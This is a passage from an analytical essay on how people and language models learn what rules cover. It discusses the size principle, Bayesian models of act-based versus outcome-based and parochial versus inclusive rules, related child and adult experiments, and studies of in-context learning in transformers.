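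Accidents add a middle rule to the nested set. Suppose there are 5 intentional ways to put the cat in the street, 5 accidental ways and 5 ways to allow it. The narrowest rule forbids only the 5 intentional ways, the middle rule also forbids the accidental ones, and the broadest forbids all 15. A learner who started with no preference among these rules would give them probabilities of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18 after seeing one intentional violation. An accident would still have a 45 percent chance of breaking the rule, so a prior learned from other laws could have a large effect on the answer.

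The studies show that experience can change people's expectations about rules, but it is less clear from them where those expectations originally came from. In the model, a child who starts with no preference and then learns nine act-based rules ends up with the same beliefs as a child born with a bias equivalent to having learned nine such rules. Both will respond to later rules in the same way, so a nativist can accept all three results by saying the innate bias is flexible. Ayars and Nichols conclude only that people might acquire the bias from experience. Stronger evidence would come from very young children, especially ones whose parents often blame them for things they failed to prevent.

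A child can form an overhypothesis that rules are act-based only after working out that earlier rules were. The size principle could explain how the child works this out, since three violations that are all acts favor an act-based rule by 8 to 1, even without a prior preference for such rules. If so, children should need several violations to work out the scope of their first rules and fewer for later ones.

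### Are violations a fair sample of what a rule forbids?

In a reply to a reader, Lopez explains that the learner expects examples to be random and representative. An experimenter can choose photographs of dogs this way, but parents' objections may be less representative.

A parent who says "don't!" is usually reacting to something a child is doing. Failures to act are harder to notice. A parent can easily see a child open the window for the cat, but may not realize that another child in the room saw the open window and left it open. So even if the household's rule were about outcomes, most of the violations the parent mentioned would be actions.

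This would weaken the inference considerably. Suppose that under an outcome-based rule, nine in ten of the violations parents mention would be cases of doing, instead of the five in ten assumed for the cat. Each violation by doing would then multiply the odds for the act-based rule by 1/0.9, or about 1.1, instead of by 2. It would take about 20 violations to reach the 8 to 1 odds that three violations gave before. A child who didn't account for what parents tend to notice would become too confident that allowing the outcome is fine. Whether the inference is rational therefore depends partly on what the child knows about how adults come to object to things.

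A bare "don't!" may not express a rule. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* compares "Don't hit your brother", which plausibly states a rule, with "Don't approach rattlesnakes", which is only advice. A child who hears "Don't dax!" can't tell whether it is a rule or advice. If children tend to assume such commands are rules, they will count some advice as evidence about what is forbidden.

Children have other evidence besides a list of violations. Lopez suggests that adults may scold a child more harshly for taking another child's cookie than for refusing to share his own. This difference would show the child that adults treat acts and omissions differently, but it isn't an instance of the size principle, because the adult objected to both. If both scoldings are for breaking the same rule, that rule can't forbid only acts.

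The example also shows that the theory doesn't fully explain one of the findings that Lopez wants to explain. The psychologist Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that people judge harm caused by action to be worse than equal harm caused by omission. In the Bayesian account, a rule either covers a case or doesn't, so the account can't make one violation worse than another without an extra assumption. It could add a second, less serious rule against failing to help, or it could treat people's uncertainty about whether a rule covers omissions as a lower degree of blame.

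### Is the account too simple?

Nativists object that the statistical account assumes the child already has the concepts of an agent, an intention, a cause and a wrong, as well as a list of candidate rules to choose between. Lopez replies that children plausibly do have innate social and normative capacities, but that these aren't specific to morality. This is a reasonable answer for concepts such as cause and intention, which people use in every part of life, but it is less convincing for the list of candidate rules. Ayars and Nichols showed that experience can shift people between act-based and outcome-based readings, but not how a child comes to consider these two readings.

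A related complaint is that the account shows only how children could learn the distinction. Nativists usually claim that learning it is improbable given how children actually develop, not that it is impossible. The experiments partly answer this complaint, because people in them do draw narrow conclusions from a few violations and do adjust their expectations. But anyone old enough to take part has already learned many rules, so following children as they learn their first ones would be a more direct test.

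The most serious objection is that moral rules are too complex for the size principle to explain fully. As Partington and colleagues acknowledge, nativists such as Mikhail stress that people arrive at fine distinctions about duties to rescue, unreasonable risks and double effect. People also recognize defenses such as self-defense, duress and honest mistakes. The size principle can explain why a learner would assume that a rule doesn't cover outcomes people only allow or cause as side effects, but it doesn't explain most of these other features.

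A rule against hitting that makes an exception for self-defense covers fewer cases than a rule against all hitting, so the size principle favors the narrower rule whenever none of the known violations were in self-defense. If one act of hitting in ten is in self-defense, each violation favors the exception by about 1.1 to 1. But about one person in ten is left-handed, so an exception for left-handed people gains just as much if none of the known violations involved a left-handed person. The size principle therefore can't explain why self-defense seems a sensible exception and left-handedness a silly one. In the number game, the prior made "powers of two except 32" implausible, and a nativist can fairly say that for moral rules, most of the moral knowledge is in the prior.

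### Duties to act and other ways of learning

May thinks a theory of moral learning should also explain rules of wide scope. Many of the ways people wrong each other are failures to show due care or consideration. His examples include unpaid debts, unanswered emails, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. If learners always preferred the narrowest rule, it would be hard to explain how they come to accept such duties.

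Nichols's account allows for wide rules, which forbid allowing an outcome as well as causing it. Under an act-based rule, a violation by allowing has zero probability, so one clear example eliminates that rule, however many violations by doing came before. In the cat example, three violations by doing put the odds at 8 to 1 for the act-based rule, but a fourth violation, by allowing, would eliminate it. Adults also state many duties directly, as when they tell a child to say sorry. May accepts that wide rules are compatible with the theory but worries that they are too common to treat as an afterthought. To answer him, researchers would have to show that people learn wide rules where adults object to failures to act, and narrow rules elsewhere.

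Reinforcement learning, in which people learn from good and bad results, is a rival to this account. Nichols argues that reinforcement alone can't explain moral judgment, and that a parent would have to be sadistic to rely on it when telling the child the rule would work. May replies that children probably learn from both instruction and reinforcement. Parents tell children not to lie but rarely list the exceptions, and children may learn that white lies are acceptable by noticing that nobody punishes such lies and that being told one doesn't hurt much.

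There is evidence that outcomes affect how much adults rely on moral rules. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) ran four experiments with a total of 2,328 people. Participants faced realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favored one choice and weighing costs against benefits favored the other, and they saw the consequences of each decision before the next dilemma. Over 13 choices, they moved towards whichever way of deciding had produced better consequences. This helps explain how much people rely on rules, but not how they infer what a rule covers from a few labelled violations. An emotional aversion to causing harm also doesn't obviously explain why learning three outcome-based rules should change how somebody reads a fourth.

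May also describes a kind of moral learning in which people reason about the rules they already hold, without statistics, reinforcement or new examples of violations. His example is Americans' attitudes towards gay people, which changed quickly across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations, so younger generations replacing older ones can explain only a small part of this. He suggests that many people came to love and respect a gay relative or friend, noticed that this conflicted with their other views, and resolved the conflict by accepting gay people in general.

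### Scope and purpose

*Learning social rules* objects that moral rules shouldn't be arbitrary, though it accepts that reading a rule narrowly makes sense for arbitrary rules and even for laws. A person who asks what a rule is for can extend it to other cases where it would serve the same purpose, as lawmakers do when they close a loophole. If the rule about the cat is meant to keep the cat safe, the lodger should close the window.

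Nichols can reply that a rational inference doesn't have to lead to a good rule. In a review of Nichols's book, Paladino (2023) emphasizes that Nichols uses "rational" in an evidential sense, meaning that the learner's conclusion fits the available evidence about what the rule is. Nichols argues separately that act-based rules suit human beings better than outcome-based ones do. In Paladino's summary, people are more likely to keep up a rule if it is simple and undemanding, fits their emotions and seems fair, and if they believe that others are following it.

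This would also help explain why most of the rules children meet are act-based, which the overhypothesis account takes as given. But as May points out, nativists can use the same advantages to explain why evolution would have favored an innate preference for act-based rules. The usefulness of such rules therefore doesn't help decide between the two theories.

The objection about purpose affects how to interpret the experiments. Researchers use unfamiliar rules so that people can't rely on what they already know. *Moral decision-making 'on the fly'*, which taught people abstract rules for this reason, concedes that real moral rules are often different because people understand their meaning. For example, they know that a rule against littering protects the environment. People who learn a rule with no apparent purpose have little to go on except the examples, so they may read it more narrowly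 than a rule whose purpose they understand.

### From "not covered" to "permitted"

A learner who decides that a rule doesn't cover a case can't yet conclude that the case is permitted. The lodger may decide that the rule about the cat doesn't cover open windows and still wonder whether leaving one open is acceptable. To conclude that it is, people need a default for cases that no rule covers.

Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, argue that people learn this default too, by assuming that whoever teaches the rules is being helpful. Anything unlisted is then probably allowed if the teacher lists only prohibitions, and probably forbidden if the teacher lists only permissions. People drew both conclusions across several experiments. When they learned one prohibition and one permission, they still tended to assume that other actions were allowed, but less so if an action could cause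 harm.

*Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test with 80 adults, who read two rules about which barns the mice on a farm could visit and then rated whether a mouse could visit a barn that neither rule mentioned, from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average rating was 5.74 after two prohibitions and 1.93 after two permissions. Among children aged four to six, 25 of the 35 who heard two prohibitions said the mouse could go into the unmentioned barn, and the older ones were more likely to say so. After two rules about barns that mice had to enter, 23 of 33 children said the mouse could not go into another one, while adults leaned slightly towards saying it could.

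## Do people also narrow whom a new rule covers?

A rule's scope includes whom it applies to as well as what it forbids. Suppose everyone in the shared house leaves dirty dishes out, but the housemate complains only when the two newest lodgers do it. The lodger might conclude that the rule applies only to new lodgers, because if it applied to everyone, the housemate would be unlikely to complain about the same two people every time.

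Some real rules cover only certain people. Partington and colleagues give the example of the Mbuti, a people of the Congo rainforest, who thought it wrong to steal from each other but fine to steal from people in villages. In a shop, only cashiers may take money from the register. Rules that bind only one group are called parochial, and rules that bind everyone are called inclusive. A parochial rule covers fewer people, so the size principle favors it whenever all the known violators belong to one group.

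### The island experiment

To test this, Partington and colleagues showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35 percent of each group wore a ribbon. A video then highlighted four ribbon-wearers from one group, the target group, with the label "This is against the rule".

Participants judged whether other individuals were breaking the rule. These included another ribbon-wearer from the target group, a ribbon-wearer from the other group, and a purple, spiky visitor who had come to the island wearing a ribbon. Participants also stated the rule in their own words. Each participant saw one version of the population, in which the target group made up 20, 50, 80 or 100 percent.

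In the 20 percent version, 7 Glerks and 28 Hibbles wore ribbons. A rule that binds only Glerks therefore covers 7 ribbon-wearers, and a rule that binds everyone covers 35. Under strong sampling, any particular violation has a probability of 1/7 under the parochial rule and 1/35 under the inclusive one, so each violation favors the parochial rule by 5 to 1. Four violations favor it by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. (Because the video highlighted four different Glerks, the exact figure is nearer 1,500 to 1, but the researchers used the simpler formula.)

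The same reasoning works for any group size. If b is the target group's share of the population, the parochial rule is b times the size of the inclusive one, and four violations favor it by 1/b⁴ to 1. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives:

p(inclusive | four violations) = 1 / (1 + 1/b⁴) = b⁴ / (1 + b⁴)

A ribbon-wearer from the other group breaks the rule only if the rule is inclusive, so the formula also gives the probability that this person is breaking it. The table compares the paper's predictions with the share of adults who said the person was breaking the rule. For the smallest group, the formula gives 0.0016, which the paper prints as 0.001.

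| Target group's share (b) | Predicted | Adults' answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| 80% | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.70 |

As predicted, the adults extended the rule beyond the target group less often when that group was smaller. The rules they stated followed a similar pattern, with 30, 33, 50 and 78 percent being inclusive, from the smallest target group to the largest. Between 83 and 92 percent of the adults applied the rule to another ribbon-wearer from the target group, with no reliable difference between the versions.

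In every version, the adults also extended the rule much more often than the model predicted. In the 100 percent version, only one group lived on the island, so both rules cover the same inhabitants. The violations therefore can't favor either rule, and the prediction of 0.50 comes only from the equal priors.

### Younger children mostly inferred inclusive rules

Partington and colleagues repeated the 20 and 80 percent versions over video calls with 120 children aged 5 to 8. The 7- and 8-year-olds behaved much like the adults. In the 20 percent version they applied the rule to the other group 38 percent of the time, which was not reliably different from the adults' 28 percent. The 5- and 6-year-olds did so 66 percent of the time.

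The difference is clearer when each child's answers about the three ribbon-wearers are taken together. The table leaves out the 22 percent of trials in which a child didn't apply the rule even to the target group.

| Age | Target group's share | Rule binds only the target group | Rule binds all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 20% | 4 of 47 trials | 29 of 47 |
| 5 and 6 | 80% | 7 of 45 | 26 of 45 |
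| 7 and 8 | 20% | 17 of 51 | 12 of 51 |
| 7 and 8 | 80% | 8 of 45 | 25 of 45 |

The younger children's judgments hardly changed with the size of the group. Across all four ages, 45 percent of the rules children stated in their own words were parochial in the 20 percent version, compared with 31 percent in the 80 percent version. The researchers take this as a sign that even the younger children noticed the group's size. But older children stated parochial rules more often, so these combined percentages are weak evidence about the younger ones.

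This age difference is unusual. Earlier studies found that children as young as three and a half use statistical evidence to infer what someone likes, with no clear change as they get older. Partington and colleagues suggest that children see preferences as personal but expect rules to be shared. They also point out that the children knew only the two groups' names and appearance, so they had little reason to expect the groups to have different rules.

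### How strong would the inclusive prior have to be?

The researchers conclude that both adults and children start with a prior for inclusive rules. Their model requires such a prior because a learner with equal priors could never favor an inclusive rule when every violator belongs to one group. They leave open where the prior comes from. People may hold an overhypothesis that norms usually apply broadly, or they may give the inclusive rule extra weight after seeing that it fits the evidence.

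A calculation that is not in the paper tests whether such a prior can explain the answers. Suppose that the share of people who extend the rule, r, matches how strongly a typical person believes that the rule is inclusive. The odds for the inclusive rule after four violations are the prior odds multiplied by b⁴, so the prior odds must have been:

prior odds for the inclusive rule = [r / (1 − r)] / b⁴

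For the 20 percent version, the required prior odds are (0.28/0.72)/0.0016, or about 243 to 1. They are about 10 to 1 for the 50 percent version and a little over 2 to 1 for the 80 percent version. Participants were randomly assigned to these versions and hadn't seen the island beforehand, so their priors should have been about the same. The next table shows what each prior would predict for all four versions.

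| Target group's share | Adults' answers | Prior of 2.25 to 1 | Prior of 10 to 1 | Prior of 243 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

No single prior fits the results for every group. The lowest prior fits the two largest groups well, but it predicts that almost nobody would extend the rule when the violators came from a 20 percent minority, and more than a quarter of the adults did.

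People responded too weakly to the group's size, and a prior can't correct this. Between the 20 and 80 percent versions, b⁴ grows by a factor of 256, so the odds for the inclusive rule should grow by the same factor whatever the prior, but the adults' odds grew by a factor of about 2.4. The boost that the researchers suggest can't correct this either if it is equally large in every version, because it then works like a bigger prior.

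*When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2020), an earlier report of the adult experiment, reached a more favorable conclusion about the model because it used a less demanding test. It plotted the model's predictions for priors between 2 to 1 and 200 to 1. With any prior in that range, the model favors the parochial rule when the target group is below about 25 percent of the population, and the inclusive rule when it is above about 85 percent. Most adults did the same at these two extremes. However, this checks only which answer the majority gave, and a model can predict that correctly while being badly wrong about how much people respond to the evidence.

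### Why did group size matter so little?

Perhaps people didn't treat the four violations as a random sample. Partington and colleagues explicitly assume strong sampling in the 2020 paper, but participants may not have made the same assumption. In the children's version, the experimenter moved a cursor to each individual and then said that this was against the rule. That could look like weak sampling, in which case a child could infer nothing about the rule from the absence of Hibbles.

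The mixture of strong and weak sampling shows how much difference this could make. Let t again be the probability that an example is strongly sampled, and suppose the weakly sampled examples come from all the ribbon-wearers on the island. Each violation then favors the parochial rule by 1 + t(1/b − 1) to 1. If t is 0.07 and the priors are equal, the mixture predicts answers of 0.27, 0.43 and 0.48 for the three versions with two groups. The adults gave 0.28, 0.39 and 0.48.

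A learner who puts little trust in the sample could give these answers without any prior for inclusive rules. This is only a possible explanation, because t was chosen to fit the answers rather than measured, and its value is below the 0.2 that Navarro and colleagues take as typical of cautious people. It also doesn't explain the 100 percent version, where equal priors predict 0.50 but the adults gave 0.70. A modest inclusive prior may well exist, but the other three versions are poor evidence of its size.

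Careless answering explains less. Participants who guessed at random would also have got the easy question, about another ribbon-wearer from the target group, wrong about half the time. In the 20 percent version, 90 percent answered it as expected, so at most about a fifth can have been guessing. Removing that many guesses lowers the share who extended the rule from 0.28 to about 0.23, and the prior needed from 243:1 to about 180:1. In the other two versions, the prior needed is still about 9:1 and 2:1.

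People may also differ in their priors. Suppose each person reports whichever rule seems more probable. A person in the 20 percent version then extends the rule only if their prior odds for inclusive rules are above 625 to 1, while in the 50 percent version odds above 16 to 1 are enough. The results would follow if 28 percent of people had prior odds above 625 to 1 and another 11 percent had prior odds between 16 and 625 to 1. This fits exactly, but a suitable spread of priors could fit almost any set of steadily rising answers.

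The answers about the visitor suggest that the two-rule model is also too simple. In the 20 percent version, 42 percent of adults applied the rule to the visitor, and 28 percent applied it to the other group on the island. If the only options were "Glerks" and "everyone", the visitor could never be the more likely offender. In the 2020 paper, a parochial rule covers the visitor with probability 0.05, but even the most generous setting gives only about 0.31.

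People may exempt the Hibbles but not the visitor because the video showed Hibbles wearing ribbons with nobody objecting, whereas the visitor had only just arrived. People do seem to learn from a lack of objections. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 adults about a diner who left a tray on the table and a pedestrian who dropped litter. They thought a norm against the behavior was more likely if a witness objected, and less likely if the witness said nothing.

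### Do people tie rules to groups automatically?

The main alternative to the statistical account is that people automatically link rules to groups. Supporters of this view often argue that norms help group members coordinate, so natural selection may have favored people who readily picked up their own group's ways and treated them as binding.

The Hibbles and Glerks come from experiments by the psychologist Steven Roberts and colleagues, which provide some of the main evidence for this view. The researchers told children that Hibbles eat one kind of berry and Glerks another. According to Partington and colleagues, most children aged 3 to 12 then said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat the Hibbles' berries, and the younger ones were especially likely to say so. Roberts and colleagues suggest that when people hear what a group usually does, they rather automatically disapprove of members who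 do something else.

The island experiment separates the two accounts by making ribbons equally common in both groups in every version. A bias that responds only to what groups usually do should therefore produce the same answers throughout, but the answers of adults and older children changed with the size of the group. The bias might still explain this change if a small group stands out more and so triggers it more strongly. The results for 5- and 6-year-olds are harder to explain, since these children saw two clearly labelled groups and still rarely inferred a parochial rule.

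Disapproval of unusual behavior may not be specific to social groups either. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites evidence that children and adults also disapprove of animals that behave unusually for their species. A general way of learning about categories explains this more easily than a special bias for human groups.

Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2021), in *Is children's norm learning rational?*, argue that researchers have often measured group bias against the wrong standard. Their meta-analysis combines 40 effect sizes from studies of 1,369 children aged 4 to 13. Earlier researchers had usually compared children's answers with chance, whereas the meta-analysis compares them with what is most probable given the evidence the children received.

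Whether children appear biased towards parochial rules can depend on the standard used to judge their answers. Suppose two groups are the same size and each child sees one violation, by a member of the first group. If 60 percent of children then say that the rule binds only that group, they appear biased towards parochial rules compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. But a learner with equal priors who assumes strong sampling would give the parochial rule a probability of two thirds, and compared with that learner, the same children lean slightly towards inclusive rules. Across the 40 effects, Partington and colleagues found no bias towards parochial rules. The children's answers were consistent with rational learning, or even with a bias towards inclusive rules.

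This is a fair criticism of the older standard, but the new one depends on the sampling assumption. Under weak sampling, the single violation leaves equal priors at 50 percent, or chance, and the 60 percent again looks like a parochial bias. If children discount examples as heavily as the adults on the island seem to have, the better standard is much closer to chance than strong sampling implies. Some of the evidence also came as general statements, such as "Hibbles eat purple berries", and it is unclear how many individual examples such a statement should count as.

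The experiment supports Partington and colleagues' conclusion that group bias isn't necessary for learning parochial norms, though they accept that it may still affect which evidence people seek out or encounter. They also suggest countering troubling parochial norms by giving learners more evidence of inclusive ones. That may work more slowly than their model implies, because people's answers changed little when the evidence changed a great deal. The experiment also used strangers and a harmless ribbon. Earlier research suggests that children treat moral norms as more inclusive than conventions, so people may start with a different prior when a rule concerns harm.

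### Would more violations make people narrow further?

Every participant saw four violations of each rule. A second round used a different garment, such as a hat, and therefore a different rule. The experiment shows that people respond to the size of the group, but it doesn't test whether they narrow the rule further as they see more violations, which the size principle also predicts.

Varying the number of violations would also distinguish a strong inclusive prior from distrust of the sample, as it did in Navarro and colleagues' experiments. The table compares two learners whose values both fit the adults' answers in the 20 percent version.

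| Violations, all from a 20% minority | Strong sampling, prior of 243 to 1 | Mostly weak sampling (t = 0.07), equal priors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.12 |

The first learner would almost always extend the rule to the other group after one violation and almost never after eight. The second would narrow the rule gradually. An experiment with a few dozen people in each condition could distinguish these patterns.

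More recent studies are relevant to this question but don't answer it. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, children saw a slideshow of an unfamiliar neighborhood, worked out how helpful people there usually were, and adjusted their own behavior to match. They didn't change how they behaved elsewhere, so they treated what they had learned as local. But the study compared only helpful and unhelpful neighborhoods. It didn't compare short and long slideshows, so it didn't test whether seeing more examples makes children apply a norm to fewer people.

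Somers (2026), in *By age 7, most children quickly spotted social biases*, describes a study in which children and adults watched for signs that somebody was treating two social groups differently. Adults and older elementary school children noticed within a few observations, and the ability seemed to change markedly between early and middle childhood. Children on the island task began to take account of group size at around the same age. Spotting unequal treatment is a different task from working out whom a rule binds, but a child who can't yet spot it would have trouble noticing that every complaint falls on the same group.

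## Should a system trained to predict text be expected to narrow?

Language models contain no formula for comparing the sizes of rules. They begin by learning to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. This training could still teach them to narrow, because a predictor that ignores the sizes of rules will predict some texts badly.

### Why prediction rewards narrowing

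Suppose the training text includes two million lists of numbers up to 100. In half of them every number is a random power of two, and in the other half every number is a random even number. The lists aren't labeled with their rule. The chance that a powers-of-two list begins with 2, 16, 4 is 1 in 343, so about 2,915 of them will. For an even-number list the chance is 1 in 125,000, so about 8 will. To predict the fourth number well, the model has to match what comes next in these 2,923 lists, and in nearly all of them the next number is a power of two.

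The ratio of 2,915 to 8 is about 364 to 1, which is the ratio the size principle gives. A predictor that still treated the two rules as equally probable would give 8 a probability of about 0.08 of coming next, instead of 0.14, and 12 a probability of 0.01, instead of about 0.00005. Training penalizes such errors through log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. On these lists, failing to narrow adds about 0.8 bits to the loss on the fourth number.

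Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain why this holds generally. An earlier DeepMind report, *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), reached a similar conclusion. Suppose each training text comes from a randomly chosen task τ, which can be any process that produces sequences. Let ξ be the probability of a text averaged over all the tasks, and π the probability that the network gives it. The network's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by:

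E[−log π(x)] − E[−log ξ(x)] = KL(ξ ‖ π) ≥ 0

KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. The best possible network therefore predicts exactly as ξ does, and for the next token ξ is:

ξ(next | text so far) = Σ p(next | text so far, τ) · p(τ | text so far)

The last term is the posterior probability of each task, so this is the same averaging over hypotheses that Tenenbaum built into his model of the number game, but here it results from minimizing the loss.

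The result depends on the network being flexible enough and on training reaching the minimum. Genewein and colleagues warn that limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs can all keep a real model from matching the ideal predictor. The prior comes from the training text. If narrow rules never produced any of that text, the ideal predictor gives them no weight, and no number of examples will change that.

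Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, had already applied this reasoning to language models. One of their prompts gives Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and breaks off at "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 continues with "Polish". They argue that a model learns to infer hidden concepts because a document tends to stick to one, as a biography does. Given a prompt, the model then infers the concept that the examples share. They proved that this can work even though prompts look unlike ordinary documents, provided that the concepts are distinct enough and the model fits its training distribution perfectly. They also trained small networks on artificial documents, and these networks learned from examples in the prompt only when the training documents were generated from hidden concepts.

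### Lists and labelled cases

Linguists have long argued about a similar problem. Children hear mostly grammatical sentences and seem to learn the grammar without being corrected. If a child guesses a language that allows too many sentences, "the sample will never tell you you're wrong", as the learning theorist Mark Gold put it in a passage quoted in *Identification of Probabilities* (2017). The size principle offers a solution, because the absence of a sentence can be evidence against a rule that allows it.

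Whether absence counts as evidence depends on what the learner is trying to predict. *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2009) distinguishes generative learners, who estimate how the sentences were produced, from discriminative learners, who only sort sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical. Only generative learners treat a sentence's absence as evidence that it is ungrammatical. People can behave like either, depending on how the problem is presented.

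A prompt can present examples to a language model either way. The table uses the two hypotheses from Padmanabhan and colleagues, with equal priors. In the first row, the learner predicts the numbers. In the second, someone else supplies the numbers and the learner predicts only the labels.

| Prompt | Likelihood under powers of two | Likelihood under even numbers | Odds for powers of two | Probability that 12 belongs |
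|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It produced 2, 16, 4" | 1/343 | 1/125,000 | 364 to 1 | 0.003 |
| "2: yes, 16: yes, 4: yes" | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |

Both rules predict all three labels with certainty, so this is weak sampling again, and the labels give no reason to narrow.

The contrast is less clear for a real model, because it was also trained to predict the numbers in such texts. In Xie and colleagues' theory, longer inputs reduce errors, so both the inputs and the labels carry information. Suppose half of all labelled lists come from testers, who pick any number up to 100 and label it correctly, and half come from teachers, who give only numbers that fit the rule. Three yeses in a row then probably come from a teacher, and the odds for powers of two rise to 324 to 1.

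Asking about 12 on the next line of the same list reverses the narrowing. A teacher whose rule was "powers of two" would never have written 12, so its appearance is evidence that the rule is "even numbers", and the probability of "yes" is 0.94. The narrowing remains only if the question clearly comes from someone else, such as a reader asking whether the program could also produce 12.

The same applies to rules of conduct. A report of three things a housemate complained about lists only violations, whereas a table of actions marked "allowed" or "forbidden" lists labelled cases. A model could see three dishes marked "forbidden" in the table without becoming more confident that coats are allowed.

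### Simple and complex tasks for small transformers

Researchers test how closely real networks approach the ideal by training small ones on tasks with known answers. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on pairs of task families. In each pair, the complex family could produce anything the simple family could.

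One pair used Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the last few. The next symbol depends on the last one in an order-1 chain and the last three in an order-3 chain. An order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two earlier symbols make no difference, so an order-1 sequence is always consistent with order 3. The researchers drew a fresh chain for every training sequence, with both orders equally likely, and then gave the transformer 300 symbols from a new chain. The transformer's predictions followed the frequencies of pairs of symbols when the chain was order 1, and the frequencies of runs of four when it was order 3.

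Deora and colleagues explain this with an approximation for how well each order s accounts for a sequence X of length T, written with V different symbols:

log p(X | s) ≈ log-likelihood of the best-fitting chain − ½ · Vˢ(V − 1) · log T

The last term penalizes free parameters. With three symbols, an order-1 chain has 6 and an order-3 chain has 54. Both fit an order-1 sequence about equally well, so the smaller penalty gives order 1 the better score.

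In the second pair, each input was a row of 10 or 20 numbers, labelled with a weighted sum of them. In the simple family, half of the weights were zero. When there were too few examples to determine all the weights, a simple and a complex solution could both fit every label, and the transformer's predictions stayed closer to the simple one.

A third experiment, with artificial grammars, is the closest to the number game. The complex grammar builds strings from the pairs ab, ba, aa and bb, while the simple one uses only ab and ba, so the simple rule also covers fewer cases. After a context from the simple grammar, the transformer's predictions closely matched that grammar.

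Even so, the evidence builds up more slowly than the size principle suggests. If all the pairs a grammar allows were equally common, ten pairs without a repeated letter would favor the simple grammar by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. But the researchers drew the probability of each pair at random, so a complex grammar might rarely produce aa and bb. Allowing for this, ten such pairs favor the simple grammar by only 26 to 1.

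The preference for simple explanations disappeared when Deora and colleagues trained transformers on the complex family alone. A transformer trained only on order-3 chains kept using order-3 statistics on order-1 sequences. This fits the Bayesian account, in which a task missing from training has no prior probability, but it also means transformers don't have this preference automatically.

The variety of the training tasks matters too. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes two Bayesian predictors that transformers come to resemble through training. One has a prior limited to the training tasks, while the other has a prior over the wider distribution from which those tasks were drawn. Which one a transformer resembled depended on how varied its training tasks were and how long it was trained. A model of the first kind would fit a new norm to the nearest rule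 from its training.

### Smaller sets or simpler rules?

Most of these experiments show a preference for simpler families of rules, which isn't the same as a preference for smaller sets. The difference is clearest in Deora and colleagues' test of GPT-4, where each example was a short string of zeros and ones with a label. The simple rule copied the first digit, and the complex rule took the majority of three digits. GPT-4's answers to new cases matched the simple rule when the examples fit both rules, but agreed more with the complex rule when the examples fit only that one.

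With five digits there are 32 possible strings, and each rule gives the label 1 to exactly 16 of them. The two sets are the same size, so the size principle doesn't predict which rule GPT-4 chooses.

A Bayesian learner could still favor the simple rule, because there are ten ways to choose three digits out of five. Suppose the learner gives half of its prior to copying the first digit and divides the other half equally among the ten majority rules. Once the examples have eliminated nine of the majority rules, the odds are 10 to 1 in favor of copying over the remaining one. Further examples that fit both rules don't change those odds. With the Markov chains, the odds for the simple family grow as a power of the sequence's length. Only the size principle multiplies the odds by the same factor with every example.

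The two preferences can also conflict, since a narrow rule often takes longer to state. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013), in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, give the example of contracting "is". "He's taller than she is" is fine, but "He is taller than she's" is not. A grammar that allows the contraction everywhere is simpler than one that states the restriction.

Their solution is to add the length of the rule to the length of the data when encoded with that rule. An item with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so a number takes 5.6 bits under "even numbers" and 2.8 under "powers of two". If stating "powers of two" takes 10 more bits than stating "even numbers", the narrower rule gives a shorter total from the fourth number on. In Bayesian terms, the length of the rule corresponds to the prior and the length of the data to the likelihood, so a preference for simplicity,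 like any fixed prior, only delays the narrowing.

A test of simplicity can penalize a model for narrowing. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) gave seven large models facts about invented categories and asked for hypotheses to explain them. Every model got more than 80 percent of the easiest problems right, but on harder ones the models often gave hypotheses that explained all the facts without being the simplest. The scoring rewards using a few rules that each explain a lot. In one example, "all rodents are mammals" scores higher than separate rules for rats and squirrels. A learner who had seen only rats and squirrels might reasonably have stopped at those two, so a low score on this measure doesn't count against the size principle.

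### Do large models pass tests of Bayesian learning?

For large models, nobody knows the distribution of tasks behind the training text, so researchers can't compare the models with an exact ideal. They can check for properties that every Bayesian learner must have. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested one called the martingale property:

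p(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) for every k

Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a biased coin and then generates flips 51 through 75 itself. Over many such runs, its average forecast for flip 76 should equal its original forecast for flip 51, because the generated flips contain no new information about the coin. If the average drifts, the model is treating the flips it generated as new evidence about the coin.

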